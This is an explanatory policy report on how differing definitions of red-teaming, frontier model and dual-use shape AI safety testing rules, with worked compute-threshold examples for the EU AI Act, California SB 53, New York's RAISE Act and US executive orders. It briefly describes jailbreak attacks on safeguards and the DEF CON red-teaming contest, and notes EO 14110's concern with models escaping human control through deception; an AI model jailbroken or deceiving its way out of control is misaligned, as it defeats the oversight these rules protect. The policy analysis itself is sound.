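# How Differing Definitions of Red-Teaming, Frontier Model and Dual-Use Change AI Safety Testing

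## The three terms and the rules that use them

AI safety testing checks whether an AI model can cause serious harm and whether the safeguards around it work. Since 2023, governments and companies in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have written such testing into statutes, executive orders, standards, codes of practice and company pledges. Here, "instrument" means any such text, binding or not. The terms "red-teaming", "frontier model" and "dual-use" recur in these instruments and do much to determine which models developers must test and how.

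The terms have no fixed meaning. In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine bills, codes and pledges in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The paper describes wide agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. The nine documents differ on which models and dangers they cover and how large a harm must be to count.

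### Where the terms came from

The term "red-teaming" comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which the enemy team was red and the home team was blue, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In computer security, which later adopted the terms, red-teamers try to break into a building or network as a real attacker would, and blue-teamers try to stop them.

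AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security and use it more loosely. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people typed prompts to try to make eight language models misbehave. Some tried to get a model to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and others tried to make it reveal a fake credit card number. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to red-teaming in the older sense. Nobody at the contest had to steal a model or tamper with its training data, as a real attacker might well try to do.

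Dual-use has a longer history in law. Export-control rules apply the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, such as a machine tool that can shape car parts or missile parts. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed item abroad. In October 2023 President Biden brought the term into AI policy with Executive Order 14110, which created a category called the dual-use foundation model.

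*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the order's definition of that category. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The definition did not depend on whether a model had both civil and military uses, so "dual-use" in EO 14110 meant something close to "dangerous". A compliance officer who knew the word from export paperwork could easily misread it.

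"Frontier model", the newest of the three terms, spread in 2023 through company and government statements. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about models more powerful than any then released, and four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In November, the British government held a summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park.

A model at the frontier in July 2023 is far behind it in December 2026, so a rule about frontier models needs a way to determine which models count. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that without one, some companies will do more than the law requires out of caution, while others will mistakenly do less and be penalized. Legislators and officials have since defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, by comparison with other models, or by leaving the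 decision to a named official.

### Models, compute and two kinds of test

A foundation model is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Most of the training needs no human labels, because the model learns by predicting one part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a text. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing. "Foundation" describes how a developer builds the model, while "general-purpose" describes what the model can do. The large language models behind chatbots fit both descriptions. A model that only reads chest scans fits neither, even if its mistakes could be serious.

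Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. An imaginary Model A with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would use 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3.0×10^25 FLOP, of training compute. Two other imaginary models are Model B, at 1.2×10^26 FLOP, or four times as much as Model A, and Model C, at 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or about a ninth as much as Model A.

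FLOP here means the total number of operations used to train a model. CSIS defines it as operations "per second", a common mistake. That rate measures the speed of the hardware, and a slow computer can reach any total if it runs for long enough. Regulators like to use the total because capability tends to rise with compute and because developers can estimate it before training begins. Several instruments set a threshold in FLOP, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's.

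Testing also comes in two kinds, which people often confuse: capability evaluations and attacks on safeguards. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. In a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, she gives the model a practice network and counts how many machines it takes over. The developer may switch the safeguards off for this test, since a refusal would hide the model's abilities. In an attack on the safeguards, she leaves them on, poses as a criminal and tries to get past the model's refusals with trick prompts known as jailbreaks.

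Testing a model's capabilities reveals little about its safeguards, and vice versa. Safeguards may be weak on a model with little hacking skill and strong on a very skilled one. EO 14110 defined its category by capability alone, so a model belonged to it even if safeguards kept users from the dangerous abilities. "Red-teaming" can mean either kind of test or both. CSET considers it one phase of a wider process and warns that a legal requirement that treats it as a synonym for testing will be "wide open for interpretation".

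### The main instruments

The table lists the instruments that matter most for large models, roughly in date order. Its fifth column covers only the three terms, so an instrument that defines a different category, as the EU AI Act does, counts as defining none of them.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Date | Binding or voluntary | Which of the three terms it defines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
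| White House voluntary commitments | US | July 2023 | Voluntary | Frontier, loosely, by comparison with models then on release; promises red-teaming without defining it | No formal end; later texts cover much of the same ground |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | China | August 2023 | Binding | None | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | US | October 2023 | Binding, mainly a duty to report | Red-teaming; dual-use, as "dual-use foundation model" | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
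| Company safety frameworks | Each company | From 2023 | Voluntary in origin | Varies by company | In use; companies revise them often |
| UK policy and the AI Security Institute | UK | From 2023 | Voluntary | None in statute; ministers speak of "frontier AI" | No frontier AI statute as of mid-November |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | International | May 2024 | Voluntary | Frontier, as "frontier AI" | Still standing; no enforcement body |
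| EU AI Act | EU | 2024 | Binding | None; its category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | The AI Office has enforced the rules for these models since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | EU | July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | None; lists red-teaming among test methods | In use |
| SB 53 | California | September 2025 | Binding | Frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
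| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | Binding | Frontier model | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | US | June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Frontier, as "covered frontier model" | In force; testing framework unpublished as of mid-October |
| White House accord | US | September 2026 | Voluntary | None reported | First deadlines fall on 31 December |

EO 14110 was the only one of these to define dual-use, and it is no longer in force. The term remains in export-control law, which the US government used in June 2026 to bar non-citizens from two Anthropic models. China's measures use none of the three terms because their duties apply to services offered to the public.

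Binding and voluntary rules overlap more than the table suggests. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties. The European Commission's AI Office now enforces those duties (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

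EO 14409 gives orders to officials but none to developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence. Even so, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in its title.

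Outsiders can hardly judge this because they cannot read the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had finalized the testing framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October, and one open question was which models it covered.

The newest American instrument is a pledge that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, identify it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" means AI. The accord asks for internal controls and independent audits. Its legal force is best described as "morally binding", the phrase in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.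 The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. Stan (2026) reports the hiring agreement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

Britain has a well-staffed government body for testing AI models, but no law requires developers to give it their models. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament of 12 October. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Institute needs developers' consent for these evaluations. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November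 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and that the Institute is not a regulator and has no guarantee of seeing a model before release.

This may change, because on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the new clause far more widely, as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause has no legal force until Parliament passes the bill, and a month later the Business, Innovation, Science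 and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the British framework.

### Five questions, and the problem of cause

Anyone who has to establish what testing a model owes under one of these instruments, or whether the developer did it, faces five questions.

1. Is the model covered? Model A is above the EU's compute threshold and below California's.
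2. Does this version count? Developers change their models after release, and an instrument may treat the result as a new model or as the old one.
3. Which dangers must the developer test for? Every US state bill that CSIS compared includes cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, while the EU adds harms such as large-scale manipulation.
4. What kind of test does the instrument call for, and who carries it out? The tester may be the developer's own staff, an outside firm or a government institute.
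5. What proof must the developer give? It might owe the public a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards, or owe a regulator a confidential report, or owe nothing.

The wording of a definition can change any of these answers, but it is much harder to show that it also changed what a developer did. A case needs to identify the wording, the model or developer it covered or left out, the testing that someone added or dropped, and how sure anyone can be that the wording was the cause. Evidence for that last point is usually the weakest, because developers have their own reasons to test, such as avoiding scandal and lawsuits, reassuring customers and knowing what they are selling.

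CSIS found that the state bills that passed were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. A developer can therefore comply with such a law without changing anything. Testing also happens where no law requires it. In 2026, when the binding order of 2023 was no longer in force, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

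Instruments also overlap. Suppose a signatory of the accord hires an outside auditor this December. The accord calls for this, and Illinois has approved a bill, SB 315, that makes third-party evaluation mandatory. The company may also have promised something similar in its own safety framework. An observer who sees only the contract cannot tell which of the three led the company to sign it, or whether it would have signed anyway.

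Some cases offer better evidence. A developer may treat two similar models differently because a rule covers only one of them, or testing may stop soon after a legislature removes the words that required it, with nothing else changing at the time. A company may also name the rule as its reason. Such statements deserve some suspicion, since a company can benefit from blaming a regulator for a late launch or from presenting a legally required test as its own initiative.

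## Is the model covered? Rules that count training compute

Under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whether a model is covered depends mainly on its training compute. A developer therefore has to estimate that figure before it can know what testing it must do, and the laws differ on what counts toward the total.

### Working out the figure

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens needs one refinement. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The other parts do no arithmetic for that token, so the estimate becomes:

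training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Counting total instead of active parameters would put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, over the EU's threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP with active parameters, a third of the threshold, and 6.0×10^25 with total parameters, six times the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) print the formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

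Model C has DeepSeek-V3's figures. Model A has the same total as before, but it is now split between a main training run and a later round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (practice by trial and reward). This is closer to how companies train models.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Main run (FLOP) | Later training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's and New York's 10^26? |
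|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4×10^25 | 0.6×10^25 | 3.0×10^25 | Yes | No |
| B | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2×10^26 | None | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | None | 3.3×10^24 | No | No |

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

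Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is within 30%. A company could in good faith report 8×10^24 FLOP for a model that used slightly more than 10^25.

### What the EU counts

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has that figure.

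The provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. Model A's provider could therefore have to notify the Commission before it finishes training the model.

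The guidelines count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards, unless the data is public. The guidelines exclude compute used for evaluations, red-teaming, failed experiments, and training any "parent" model used in distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

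Suppose a company distils Model B into a smaller student with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6.0×10^24 FLOP. If Model B generated half of those tokens, that took another 5.0×10^24 FLOP, at two operations per token for each of Model B's active parameters. The total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the company published the synthetic text, the count would fall to 6.0×10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply, although the student would be the same model. The 1.2×10^26 FLOP used to train Model B doesn't count toward the student's total in either case.

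A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, a provider can't argue that safeguards make its model safe, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities. It has a better chance if it argues that the model is too weak to count as "high-impact". The Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level, so a model that led the field in 2023 may no longer qualify. Model A's provider might well succeed by showing that its model has poor benchmark scores compared with this year's leading models.

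The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists criteria such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. Designation could make the rules apply to Model C or the student. The provider would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

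Model C's provider has some duties even without designation. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only an indication, and a model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. They do not have to carry out the systemic-risk evaluations.

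The Commission arrived at 10^23 FLOP after changing the figure in its consultation draft. According to the guidelines, the draft had relied partly on models below 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission decided were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had built them purely for research. The change probably had no effect on safety testing, since models that small required only paperwork.

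A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original's training. For Model A, that threshold is 1.0×10^25 FLOP, far more than a bank would use to adapt a chatbot for its customers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the final version limits this rule to outside modifiers. A later section discusses how the original developer's new versions count.

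A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modifier of Model B therefore becomes a provider at 4.0×10^25 FLOP if it knows Model B's total, but at only a twelfth of that if the developer keeps the total secret and the modifier can't estimate it.

The Commission does not expect many modifiers to qualify at present. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

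### What California counts, and the revenue test

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in Executive Order 14110. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Model A's developer used another 8×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26 and Model A would become a frontier model.

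The statute does not mention synthetic data, so the student of Model B stays near 6.0×10^24 FLOP regardless of how its developer obtained the text. It also gives developers no way to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and it gives officials no power to add a model below it.

The position of companies that modify another developer's model is less clear. The count covers changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could mean that anyone who fine-tunes Model B starts from 1.2×10^26 FLOP. But the definition of a frontier developer covers someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute, which suggests that a company doing a little fine-tuning is not one. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are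 covered.

Most of SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Yes | No |
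| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Yes | No |
| Publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

Developers below the revenue threshold have no duties that concern testing. If a start-up with $400 million in revenue trains Model B, it must publish the languages the model supports but not whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The start-up is also exempt from the civil penalties, which apply to large frontier developers, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Gluck adds that neither state's law requires any specific test, even of large developers. Large developers must describe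 how they assess catastrophic risk and then follow that description.

### How the state laws narrowed

SB 53 was California's second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers would have had to assess a model for critical harms before releasing it, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

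Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 figure he had criticised. It dropped the audit, the repeatable test records and the ban on risky releases, and added the revenue test. Its definition of a frontier model is wider than SB 1047's in one respect, because it has no $100 million cost floor.

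The developers who gained most from the new definitions are companies like the imaginary start-up, with a very large model and modest sales. For other developers, the lighter testing duties came from changes to the duties themselves and had little to do with the definition of a frontier model. No company stopped a test that SB 1047 had required, because the bill never became law. Politics is the more likely explanation for the lighter duties. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, although several industry groups still opposed the bill or wanted it amended.

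A definition played a more direct part in New York. As first introduced, the RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations with a compute cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them. The legislature then limited the distillation clause to models that cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed that version, found in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed on condition that the legislature amend it, and that her memorandum objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity".

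The replacement, signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's definition. It narrows coverage by removing the distillation clause and widens it by removing the cost floor.

Removing the distillation clause excludes models like the student from the definition. At the Commission's assumed chip speed and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the student would cost about $6.7 million to train, enough to make it a frontier model under the December text. Under the March text it is far below the threshold, so its developer no longer has to apply a safety and testing protocol to it, even though it may have most of Model B's abilities.

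Removing the cost floor extends the law to more models, or will as computing gets cheaper. Training Model B would take about 67 million chip-hours, which would cost $135 million at $2 an hour but $94 million at $1.40. The December text calculated cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so it would not have covered Model B at the lower price, but the March text treats it as a frontier model at any price.

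The March text also changed which companies count as large. The December text defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's revenue test. The start-up with $400 million in sales that spent $135 million on training therefore no longer counts as a large developer.

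The amendments also weakened the testing duties for every developer. The December text required a detailed description of the testing procedure, including tests of whether someone could misuse or modify the model or use it to create another frontier model. It also required records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and it barred deployments that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March text replaces these requirements with a published framework and summaries of risk assessments. Cooley says the amendments also removed an annual independent audit, but the bill the legislature passed contains no such audit.

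The March wording almost certainly removed distilled models from the law. Davis Wright Tremaine links the amendments to Hochul's concerns and to alignment with California. There is no sign that the change altered anyone's testing. Under its own terms, the December text took effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the replacement, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

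### How many models fall between the thresholds

Until recently, most large models were, like Model A, covered in Europe but not in California. The research organisation Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to mid-2025. It estimated that 23 of them used no more than 10^26 FLOP and that two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, used more. It gave no figure for the other eight, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

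The 23 include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2 and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The Act presumes that these models pose systemic risk if their providers offer them in the EU, but SB 53 does not treat them as frontier models. The difference may not yet have led to extra testing, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The list is old for this field, and the proportions have probably changed a good deal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 for the end of 2028. If those forecasts hold, about half the models above the EU's threshold will also be above California's,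 compared with two of the 25 for which Epoch AI had estimates in 2025.

This growth puts particular pressure on the EU's threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would exclude models like A, but it would also make the Commission depend more on designation to reach small but capable models.

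### Whether compute is a fair measure of danger

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary and points to training methods that reach similar results with less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better data and new model designs can raise capability without more compute. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, is a further problem because most of the computation behind the student's abilities went into training the teacher.

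Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how large the error is. It estimated the compute of secretive developers' models from their benchmark scores, and it checked the method on models whose compute was known. In that check, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but it scored like a model that used 1.5×10^25, which is above it. Compute therefore separates Model B from a model a hundred times smaller quite reliably, but it is a poor guide to which of two models near the threshold is more capable.

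Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability. They work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better with more time. The laws count the computation used in training, including reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation the model uses to answer. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by giving it longer to think, without changing its legal status. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores.

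In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by further training of V3, and reported results close to o1's on mathematics and programming tests. Neither R1 nor V3 is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's presumption therefore did not apply to R1, and DeepSeek did not have to do a systemic-risk evaluation unless the Commission designated the model. It is unknown whether the threshold led DeepSeek to test less. DeepSeek's duties in China depend on different rules, which a later section covers.

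The main argument for using compute is that it can be estimated before training, while capabilities can't be evaluated until there is a model to test. By then, a company may have spent a hundred million dollars and announced a release date. Capability tests would also need agreed benchmarks, which go out of date quickly, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. Compute is harder to fake and costs almost nothing to measure.

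The weakness of a training-compute threshold is that outsiders cannot easily check whether a model meets it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their totals. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP, a range with California's threshold in the middle. The public could not tell from that estimate whether SB 53's definition covered the model.

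*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. The EU's system comes close to this, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criticisms apply more strongly in California and New York, where compute determines whether a model is a frontier model and nobody can correct a mistake in an individual case.

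### Regulating large developers instead

A law could instead apply to every developer with revenue above a certain level and cover all of its general-purpose models, however much compute each one used. The company that trained Model B would then have to test the student too, as well as any reasoning model it built from an older model with little extra compute. Regulators would not need to estimate compute, because they could check revenue in audited accounts.

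Much of what the state laws require already concerns the company more than any one model. A safety framework under SB 53 must cover the security of unreleased models, internal governance, incident response and the risks of using models inside the company. It would make little sense for a company to apply these practices to Model B but not to another of its models trained with 9×10^25 FLOP.

SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model, so it can exempt a developer from duties but cannot extend the law to more models. A company test would address the objection about distillation only if it extended duties to models below the compute threshold.

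A revenue threshold can miss a new laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a very large model before it sells anything. A threshold based on compute spending, which New York used in its December text, would identify such a laboratory sooner, but regulators would again need figures that companies keep private. Revenue also includes sales unrelated to AI. Under a rule based on revenue alone, a supermarket chain that built a modest language model could have to do more testing than a specialist laboratory with a far more capable one.

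No size test covers a small company with a dangerous model. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can determine their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would have to pass any changes the department recommends.

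## Is the model covered? Rules that compare capabilities or let officials decide

A rule can also define a frontier model without counting compute. The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 compare a model with the best existing models, and US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves the decision to an official. Both methods depend on what a model can do, which training compute only approximates. But they make it harder for a developer to work out in advance whether its model is covered.

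### Comparing a model with the best ones

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which records pledges made in July 2023, contains an early comparison of this kind. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised red-teaming, among other things, but their promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as models that a new one would have to surpass. Eight more companies made commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

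Three more definitions followed within a year. The Frontier Model Forum wrote one that helped determine which companies could join. The British government put one in a discussion paper before the Bletchley Park summit, and 16 companies accepted a very similar one in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

| Text | Operative words | Does a tie with the best model count? | Who makes the comparison? |
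|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | No | Each company |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | No | The Forum, when it admits members |
| UK government, October 2023 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Yes | Nobody named; the paper imposed no duties |
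| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Yes | Each company |

Suppose the best model released in 2025 scores 70 on some agreed measure of overall ability. Model A comes out in January 2026, also scoring 70, and no better model has been released since. Model A is a frontier model under the British and Seoul wording but not under the White House and Forum wording, so a signatory using the latter could release it without the promised red-teaming and without breaking its commitment.

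The word "exceed" made some sense in 2023, when the main worry was abilities that nobody had yet seen in a released model. If the public has used one model for a year without disaster, an equally capable one adds little new risk, provided its safeguards are as good. Red-teaming is partly meant to test whether they are.

The date of the comparison matters even more than the tie. If "current" and "today's" refer to the day of release, neither wording covers Model A if it comes out in December 2026, when the best models score 85. But those words could also refer to the day the text was written. Both wordings would then cover Model A, because a model that equals the best of 2025 is far ahead of anything from 2023.

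| When Model A comes out, with a score of 70 | "Exceed" | "Match or exceed" |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, when the best existing model scores 70 | Not covered | Covered |
| December 2026, when the best existing model scores 85 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Either date, if the comparison is with the best models of 2023 | Covered | Covered |

The White House text supports both readings because it refers to the "current industry frontier", which changes, and to a fixed list of named models. If the changing frontier is the standard, the pledge covers a few record-breaking models a year. If the list is the standard, it covers nearly every large model now on sale. The Seoul text leaves out "today's" but doesn't give a date either.

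Inflection signed the July pledge, but the pledge did not cover its Inflection-2.5 model. The company announced the model in March 2024 and said it came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. It was therefore not "overall more powerful" than GPT-4, so on either reading of the July wording, Inflection did not owe the promised red-teaming for it. There is no evidence that Inflection tested the model any less as a result.

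A company that makes the comparison itself also has a lot of discretion, because none of the four texts specifies which benchmarks to use or how close two scores must be to count as a match. A small model built for hacking could be the best in the world at it and still fall outside a definition based on "overall" capability, if it is mediocre at everything else. And because the Seoul text does not limit the comparison to released models, a developer would strictly need to know how good its competitors' unreleased models are.

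Comparative definitions have the advantage of never needing an update, while the EU has to keep revisiting its 10^25 FLOP threshold. They suit a pledge, where a company that interprets the wording in its own favour risks only embarrassment. In a statute with fines, companies and regulators would end up disputing the same vague wording in court.

### How Executive Order 14409 decides

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* repeats the 2023 British wording almost exactly to describe the "covered frontier models" of EO 14409. This description is wrong because the order's category depends on skill at cyber operations. A model could match the best models overall and still lack that skill, or have the skill while being weaker overall.

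Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to set up the system. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency).

Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the score or level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. This is a capability evaluation, and the order does not require testing how well the model's safeguards hold. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not affect the designation.

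The decision then goes to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The order is loosely worded. It first directs the departments to determine the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, this has the director set the threshold and leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Commentators generally assume the director does both.

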